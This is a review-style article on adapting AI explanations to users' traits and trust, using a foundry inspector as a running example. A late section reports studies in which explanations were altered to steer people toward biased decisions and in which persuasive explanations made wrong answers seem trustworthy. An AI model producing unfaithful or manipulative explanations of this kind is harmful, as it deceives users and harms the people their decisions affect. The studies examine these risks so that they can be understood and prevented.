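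Overt feedback is still worth collecting. When two types of explanation lead to equally good decisions, a user's preference is a good reason to choose between them, and the balanced system gives preference the most influence where mistakes are unlikely. But optimising for preference alone is dangerous. If the foundry's adviser chose explanations by thumbs ratings, its designers would need to judge the result by something the adviser doesn't optimise, such as how often inspectors accept its verdicts on castings with planted defects.

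The balanced system did no better than always showing a sentence. Silva and colleagues conclude that the balanced system can match the best single explanation type without a preliminary study to identify it. This would be valuable, but 12 people are too few to show that two systems are equally good. The significant results also need repeating, since the researchers ran 20 tests across the four comparisons and none gave a p-value below 0.01.

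The task also suited the method unusually well. The system had the correct turn for every junction, whereas a foundry may not find out for months whether it judged a casting correctly. Real explanations also rarely signal an error as clearly as a mention of the radio does.

### Learning which support helps

In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) try only to reduce mistakes and don't consider preferences. Their tool, Modiste, chooses for each case whether to show a person an AI system's answer, other people's opinions, or nothing. It uses a contextual bandit, a method that learns which option works best in each situation by trying the options and recording the results.

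The version of Modiste that worked best looks up the most similar cases the person has already judged. Suppose the inspector was wrong on three of five similar castings when she worked alone and on one of five when she saw the adviser's verdict. Modiste would probably show her the verdict this time, though it sometimes tries an option it has used little. Because it keeps track of similar cases, it can help her with gas bubbles and let her judge cracks on her own, whereas Silva and colleagues' counts cover all junctions together.

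Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste on 80 people. In one task, 30 of them identified animals in 100 images. The researchers made the AI system reliable on deer and cats, and the human opinions reliable on horses and frogs. Participants made fewer errors with Modiste's best version than with the same support every time or with a fixed policy based on ten earlier participants (p < 0.001). Only five people used each version, but the effect was large.

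In the other task, 50 people answered 60 questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and US foreign policy, with or without answers from a language model. People did better with Modiste than alone, but no better than when the model's answers were always shown. Most people did better with the model on every topic, so there was little to personalise. Modiste did learn to withhold the model's answers from some people who were good at mathematics, where the model was weak.

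Personalisation only matched the best single option in the question task, as in the driving simulator, but beat it in the image task, where the researchers had made sure that no single option worked for everything. A foundry should therefore check whether different inspectors or defects need different support before it builds such a system. If one explanation works best nearly everywhere, finding it will be cheaper than personalising.

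Modiste also assumes that a person's strengths stay the same. An inspector who has become expert on gas bubbles could keep getting help with them because of mistakes she made in her first month. Giving more weight to recent cases would reduce this problem, but would leave the tool fewer cases to learn from. The tool also needs immediate feedback on whether each decision was right.

### Personality and reading ability

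Some traits are stable enough that they need measuring only once. In *Personalized XAI for AI-driven Personalization*, Conati, Verbert and colleagues review two experiments on whether such traits affect who benefits from explanations. In one, 71 people made playlists with a music recommender, once with explanations available and once without. Those with a low need for cognition, meaning they don't much enjoy effortful thinking, were more confident in their playlists when they had explanations.

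The other experiment used a tutoring program that gives students hints as they learn an algorithm. Students who could ask why they had received a hint trusted the hints more than those who could not. But the explanations made good readers less confused about the hints and poor readers more confused, probably because the explanations contained so much text. They also improved learning for students low in conscientiousness, the tendency to follow rules and instructions, but worsened it for highly conscientious students.

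Conati and colleagues suggest actively offering explanations to people who benefit from them but may not look at them unprompted. The tutoring results give this some support because they include a measure of learning. The music results give it less because the only benefit was that people felt more confident. Pressing explanations on everyone with a low need for cognition might give them unwarranted confidence. The tutoring experiment examined 11 traits, so one or two may have seemed to matter by chance.

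Personality questionnaires take time, and employees may not want their employer to have the answers. Conati and colleagues report attempts to infer traits from behaviour instead. Eye tracking identified high or low reading proficiency with 68% accuracy after 30 seconds, and activity logs identified conscientiousness with 85% accuracy after about two minutes. Identifying need for cognition with 67% accuracy took most of a session.

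Over months of work, users change most in what they know, and a system can't detect this learning from their traits. Traits are more useful on the first day, when the system hasn't yet seen the user make mistakes. The foundry could start inspectors who find long texts difficult on short explanations with a marked image, then choose later explanations based on their results on castings with known defects.

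## Changing explanations as trust rises and falls

An inspector's trust in her AI adviser can drop after it misses a single crack, while her reading ability hardly changes over a week. Some researchers therefore want systems to adjust their explanations to the user's current level of trust. Such a system estimates how much the user trusts it, compares this with how much trust is warranted in the current case, and chooses an explanation that should narrow the gap. It then records what the user does and repeats the process.

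Suppose the adviser approves two cracked castings on Tuesday, and the inspector begins to reject its verdicts. If its next verdict is based on a clear image of a kind it nearly always judges correctly, it should give her reasons to take that verdict seriously. By Friday, after a long run of correct verdicts, she accepts one on a blurred image within a second. The adviser should now point out what it may have missed.

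### Showing more or less

An early version of this loop came from control engineering. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) asked people to search 15 simulated buildings per mission, half of which hid gunmen, and to choose light or heavy armour before entering each one. A search took 3 seconds in light armour, plus 20 seconds to recover if gunmen were inside, and always took 7 seconds in heavy armour. A robot that was right 70% of the time surveyed each building and recommended which armour to wear. With low transparency, it gave only its finding and recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger its sensors had measured, and high transparency added seven thermal images that people could judge for themselves.

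The researchers used the choices of 196 people to fit a hidden-state model called a partially observable Markov decision process. It has hidden states for trust and workload, each low or high, and infers them from whether people follow the advice and how long they take. Unlike a plain hidden Markov model, it also includes the system's own actions, so a program can calculate which level of transparency should lead to the best results over the coming decisions. The program tries to maximise

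score = ζ × decision score + (1 − ζ) × speed score

where the decision score counts the seconds lost to armour and injuries, and the speed score counts the seconds spent deciding. With ζ = 0.5, the program never showed the thermal images, because people took too long to study them. With ζ = 0.91 or 0.95, it showed them when the person was very likely to be in the high-trust state and so might follow bad advice.

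Akash and colleagues tested these policies on new groups of 100 and 97 people. People who always saw the images made the best decisions but were slow. The adaptive policies fell between constant high and constant low transparency on both decisions and speed, letting designers trade one for the other. But a system that switched between levels at random would probably also fall in between. The researchers didn't test one, so we can't tell how much the trust estimates contributed.

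The time lost with each choice helps to explain why the images mattered so much. When the robot recommended light armour, it was wrong 30% of the time, so people who followed it lost an average of 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for heavy armour. Without further evidence, people should have ignored every recommendation of light armour, even though the robot was usually right. How much trust a system deserves therefore depends on the consequences of its errors as well as their frequency.

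As in Li and colleagues' model, the hidden "trust" state is closer to a tendency to accept advice than to trust itself. People followed the advice 98% of the time in the high state and almost always rejected it in the low state.

### Arguing for and against the advice

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason asked people directly how much they trusted a simulated AI adviser and changed the argument they saw. Each participant made 30 decisions. For each one, they answered alone, saw the adviser's answer and confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning which answer was right, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the adviser to help them. Laypeople with a degree answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses. One version of the adviser was right 71% of the time and stated confidence that matched its accuracy. A second version,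 which only laypeople used, was right 64% of the time and overstated its confidence.

In a preliminary experiment, trust predicted what people did next. Doctors accepted 26% of wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Average switch rates at each trust level correlated with trust at 0.80 to 0.95. These correlations use group averages, which hide most of the variation between individual decisions, so they are not directly comparable to the much lower 0.25 that Spillner and colleagues found.

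Srinivasan and Thomason used these results to set two trust thresholds. When trust was below 5, the adviser added a supporting explanation of three or four sentences. When trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, which still supported the answer but gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. For a seven-year-old boy with a hoarse voice and a recent cold, the adviser argued in its supporting explanation that these symptoms pointed to acute laryngitis. In its counter-explanation, it noted that pain around his right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis instead.

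The researchers tested each type of explanation on three groups. One group never saw it, one saw it on every question, and one saw it only when their trust crossed the threshold. Each group had either 30 laypeople for each version of the adviser or 20 doctors. The table compares the threshold groups with the groups that saw no explanations, and each range covers the three settings. Total inappropriate reliance is the over-reliance rate plus the under-reliance rate.

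| | Trust below 5, supporting explanation | Trust above 8, counter-explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the targeted error | Under-reliance, 13–31% | Over-reliance, 10–23% |
| Reduction in total inappropriate reliance | 9–38% | 19–36% |
| Improvement in final accuracy | 10–19% | 8–20% |

Most of the improvements at low trust and all of those at high trust were statistically significant. When the researchers used both rules in the same session, laypeople and doctors made more accurate decisions than with either rule alone.

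Constant explanations helped less and sometimes did harm. Supporting explanations on every question lowered the doctors' accuracy. Among laypeople with the well-calibrated adviser, they increased under-reliance when trust was low. Constant counter-explanations led to worse decisions when trust was high and the adviser was overconfident. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw supporting explanations saw so many misleading ones that they stopped believing them. They also suspect that people examined counter-explanations less closely when these were constant. Habituation would explain this reduced scrutiny, though nobody measured attention.

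Part of the benefit may have come from making people wait. They could not answer for 15 seconds after a supporting explanation appeared, which gave them a reason to read it. Many participants in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, which also studied people revising their answers, spent very little time on the explanations.

Srinivasan and Thomason tested delays without explanations in a separate experiment with laypeople. A forced 10-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was above 8. When trust was below 5, a 10-second message before the advice, saying that the AI was thinking, had little effect. The message was also untrue, because the adviser did no extra work in that time. A pause is easy to add and contains no claims that could mislead anyone, so a foundry could try it before building anything more complicated.

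These results need repeating with more people. The main comparisons cover only moments of low or high trust, but explanations can change which people have those moments. If supporting explanations quickly restore mild sceptics' trust, the people who still have low trust will be harder to persuade than the low-trust people in the group without explanations. People whose trust stays low also make more of the low-trust decisions. The researchers found a similar pattern when they averaged each person's results first, but most conditions then had fewer than ten people for each error rate.

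### A trial with a real language model

Srinivasan and Thomason then replaced the simulated adviser with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model, and tested it on 60 laypeople in two groups. For each question, the model generated ten arguments, each ending in an answer. The most common answer became its advice, and the share of the ten arguments that reached it became its confidence. When trust was low, the system showed one of the arguments for the advice. When trust was high, it showed an argument for the other answer, if the model had produced one.

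| | No explanations | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when trust was below 5 or above 8 | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance when trust was below 5 | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance when trust was above 8 | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The improvements are similar to those with the simulated adviser, although people with high trust still accepted two in five of the wrong answers. The method has no counterargument to show if all ten lines of reasoning reach the same wrong answer, and the model then reports full confidence. In the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, confident errors like these did lasting damage to trust.

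The real model at least produced the reasoning that accompanied its answer, whereas the simulated adviser picked its answers by a weighted random draw. Another language model then wrote a convincing case for whichever answer was drawn. Those explanations were useful but not faithful, since there was no reasoning for them to describe.

### How much trust the system deserves

Fixed thresholds leave out the loop's central comparison, between the user's trust and the adviser's accuracy. A rating of 9 may be reasonable for a very accurate adviser, and Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust is less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than the user. Suppose an inspector who trusts the adviser at 9 disagrees with it on 200 castings, and the adviser is correct on 180 of them. Counter-explanations make her more careful with its advice on the 20 it gets wrong, but also lead her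 to reject more of its advice on the 180 it gets right.

| | Without counter-explanations | With counter-explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she rejects | 18 of 180 (10%) | 27 of 180 (15%) |
| Wrong advice she accepts | 10 of 20 (50%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Total inappropriate reliance | 60% | 50% |
| Wrong final verdicts | 28 | 34 |

Total inappropriate reliance falls by a sixth, but she makes six more mistakes. The two can move in opposite directions because the measure gives 20 wrong verdicts as much weight as 180 right ones. Accuracy rose in the experiments, but their advisers were wrong much more often. A foundry with a better adviser should check the number of wrong verdicts and the consequences of each. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest a similar weighting for systems whose makers fear one kind of error more than the other.

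Explanations can also adapt to the system's confidence. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes systems that explain alternative answers when their confidence is low and only the top answer when it is high. This rule doesn't require estimating the user's trust, but it fails when the system is confidently wrong. The foundry could use both trust and confidence, showing counter-explanations only when the inspector's trust is high and the adviser's confidence is low. In the example above, this would prevent most of her doubts about verdicts she should have trusted, as long as the adviser's confidence was a good guide to its accuracy.

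The thresholds also come from people who learned the right answer after every decision. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which participants relied more on language models that had given helpful advice than on ones that had given unhelpful advice, but only if the participants learned the correct answers afterwards. Where this feedback comes late, as in a foundry, a rating below 5 may not mean the same thing as it did in the laboratory.

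### Estimating trust without asking

Outside an experiment, users won't rate their trust after every decision, so Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate it from the interaction log alone. They developed five estimators on 45 sessions and tested them on 900 decisions from 30 sessions with other users.

| Estimate based on | Correlation with stated trust | F1, high trust | F1, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
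| The AI's accuracy over the last five decisions | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| The AI's accuracy minus the user's | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Smoothed record of right and wrong advice | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| The same, weighted by the AI's confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Regression model of changes in trust | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Even the best correlation, 0.51, accounts for only about 26% of the variation in stated trust. The F1 columns show how well each estimate picked out the moments when the system should act. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged moments that really were moments of low trust, with recall, the share of low-trust moments that the system flagged:

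F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector of low trust has an F1 score of 1. Suppose an inspector's trust is low at 20 of 100 moments, and the adviser flags 20 moments as low trust, 10 of them correctly. Precision and recall are both 50%, so F1 is 0.5. The inspector gets ten supporting explanations when she needs them and ten when she doesn't, and she gets none at the other ten moments when her trust is low.

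A system could reach an F1 of 0.5 without distinguishing low trust from high. If trust were low a third of the time, flagging every moment would give a precision of 33% and a recall of 100%, and so an F1 of 0.5. That system would show explanations constantly, the policy that did worse in the experiments. Srinivasan and Thomason conclude that records of interactions are not enough to detect low and high trust accurately.

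Adapting explanations to a mistaken estimate of trust can do more harm than not adapting them. If the adviser takes an overtrusting inspector for a sceptic, it will argue for its verdict when she needs a reason to doubt it. The easiest remedy is to keep asking people to rate their trust, but less often, and to estimate trust between ratings with a model such as Guo and Yang's Beta model. That model uses each person's own ratings, whereas the five estimators had none from the people whose trust they estimated. Asking for ratings seems to do little harm in itself. Srinivasan and Thomason found similar accuracy among people who rated their trust after each question (61.9%) and people who never did (60.2%).

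An explanation that gives both sides avoids the problem, because the system can show it to everyone. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this on high-school graduates, with about 25 per group. Each participant judged a language model's answers to eight university-entrance problems that were too hard for most participants to check. Four of the answers were right.

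| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| A case for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| A case for and a case against | 68% | 47% |

The one-sided explanation made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. The two-sided explanation made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation. Each figure is based on only about 100 judgments, so a gap of six points could easily be chance. Eight problems are also too few for people to become habituated to the explanations, and constant counter-explanations lost some of their value over 30 decisions in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments. A two-sided explanation is still a sensible default for a system that can't estimate trust well, because it does less damage when the estimate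 is wrong.

### Explanations driven by sensors

Rescue workers can't stop to rate their trust, even occasionally. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes inferring it from bodily signals instead. In the proposed design, EEG and pupil size indicate workload, heart activity and skin conductance indicate stress, and face, gaze and voice indicate emotion. The system also scores its own performance from 0 to 1.

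A set of rules then turns these readings into an estimate of low, medium or high trust. Under one rule, trust is rated low when workload and stress are high and emotion is negative. The rules use fuzzy logic, in which categories overlap, so a workload of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 counts as two-thirds medium and one-third high. The trust estimate therefore changes gradually with the readings. This estimate determines when an explanation appears, how long and detailed it is, and whether the user sees or hears it. For example, an overloaded drone operator might hear only that the path is clear and the certainty is high, then get detailed maps once the workload drops.

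Fernando and colleagues have not tested whether their framework's rules identify trust correctly or whether the resulting explanations help anyone, and they leave both to future work. One rule infers low trust from high workload or negative emotion alone, but a rescuer in a burning building may feel both while still trusting the AI. The drone example also treats high heart rate variability as a sign of strain, although this measure tends to be higher when people are relaxed.

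A deeper problem is the framework's goal that explanations should ultimately increase trust and reduce mental effort. When the AI performs poorly, Fernando and colleagues recommend corrective or reassuring explanations and signs of confidence to win trust back. But an operator who loses trust in a drone because it keeps making mistakes is reacting sensibly. The rules use the drone's performance to estimate how much the operator trusts it, but they should also use that performance to estimate how much trust the drone deserves. The researchers do call for safeguards against miscalibrated trust but haven't yet designed any.

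*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment that shows why raising trust is the wrong goal. When the AI was wrong, people performed best with the kinds of help they trusted and liked least. The paper recommends making users think about why the advice might be wrong before they accept it. A system that tries to repair every fall in trust would avoid doing this, since it is likely to lower trust further.

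### Could these systems manipulate people?

A system that can tell when someone is easy to persuade could exploit those moments. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Li and Yin, 2024) tested whether a model of human behaviour could help steer people's decisions through the explanations they see. Li and Yin collected decisions from 272 people on four tasks: judging incomes, judging the risk that defendants would reoffend, spotting biased text and spotting toxic text. Each explanation gave every feature of a case a score for how far it had pushed the AI towards its answer. Li and Yin trained a small neural network to predict people's decisions from the case, the AI's advice and these scores. Its predictions were right 65% to 79% of the time.

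They then searched for scores that would make a chosen decision most likely. The search started from random numbers and required only that the scores support the AI's recommendation overall, so the resulting explanations didn't have to reflect the AI's actual reasons.

In one experiment, the scores in the altered explanations nudged people towards judging men as high earners and women as low earners, or Black defendants as likely to reoffend and white defendants as unlikely to. In three of the four tasks, new participants who saw these scores made significantly more unfair decisions than people who saw ordinary explanations, although the AI's recommendations were the same. In another experiment, the scores nudged people towards the answer favoured by a combination of human and AI judgment, and accuracy improved in three of the four tasks. People did not rate the altered explanations as significantly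 less useful, transparent or trustworthy than ordinary ones in either experiment. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation and so could not compare the two, but users of a real system would not be able to either.

Language models can do something similar with words. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) gave more than 200 people persuasive explanations for wrong answers. People trusted these answers nearly as much as right answers with honest explanations, so a designer looking only at trust ratings would have seen almost nothing wrong. The most effective explanations resembled expert communication, with citations or statistics, a neutral tone and reasoning that suited the subject. Styles that didn't fit the task sharply reduced trust. People who already trusted AI were among the most vulnerable. Trust on each task depended mainly on that task's explanation, and it declined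 only gradually as people caught more of the misleading ones.

There is less evidence that tailoring a message to the individual makes it more persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people in the United Kingdom whether to approve a flood-protection budget that experts had recommended for a fictional city. A chatbot then argued against the experts. It used the same arguments for everyone, but for half the participants it explained them through the person's work, studies or hobbies. Some participants also got a warmer tone, with praise and emojis.

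Between 54% and 60% of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the chat, and neither tailoring nor warmth detectably changed this. The plain, neutral chatbot lowered people's confidence in the experts the most. Because there was no correct answer, the experiment measured persuasion, not over-reliance. The chatbot mentioned each person's background openly, which may have made the tailoring look like a sales technique, so covert tailoring could work differently.

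Yazan and colleagues describe conflicting earlier results on personalisation. In one experiment, when given personal information about participants, the language model GPT-4 persuaded them better than human opponents did, while a study of political messages with 77,000 participants found personalisation ineffective. The closest comparison with adaptive explanations is a 2026 experiment that matched explanations to the criteria people used in their own decisions. This matching increased agreement with the AI's advice in two of three tasks. Changing the substance of an explanation to suit a person may therefore influence them more than mentioning their hobbies does.

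The manipulation objection is sound, but it also applies to systems that don't adapt. Li and Yin steered people with one model for everyone, and Yazan and colleagues' chatbot changed most people's minds without knowing anything about them. A system that tracks trust could also press a bad recommendation when the user is least critical, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Correct reliance and disclosure

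Srinivasan and Thomason reply that models of users' trust should be used to help people recognise when their trust is distorting their judgment. They oppose using the models to misrepresent what the AI believes, and encourage designers to tell users about the modelling. In practice, this means rewarding the system for correct final decisions and never for higher trust or more frequent agreement.

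Li and Yin's helpful explanations aimed at correct decisions, but people had no way to notice when the target was wrong. Explanations with a good purpose also need to be true, as Chakraborti and colleagues required of their planning systems. An adviser could follow the same rule by choosing which true statements to show. The false message about thinking would break this rule, and so would a persuasive case for an answer the system had picked at random.

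A system that chooses among true statements still leaves some out. Researchers call this selective transparency. The system reveals its reasons in stages, either on request or, as in *Adjust for Trust*, according to the user's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason warn that it won't suit every setting. Under their rules, a sceptical user sees only arguments for the advice, even if the system also has arguments against it. A sceptical inspector might think the system is trying to sell her on the advice. The adviser could instead always make both cases available and use her trust only to decide which one opens first. The foundry could also log each choice, so that an auditor can check whether the adviser left out arguments against its advice on castings that later failed.

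Srinivasan and Thomason did not test whether disclosure changes the results. Disclosure might make people more critical of every explanation, or just irritate them. It would also let them control the system. An inspector who knows that a rating above 8 brings counter-explanations and delays can avoid both by answering 8, and her ratings would no longer measure her trust. If she can turn the adaptation off, she has less reason to give a false rating.
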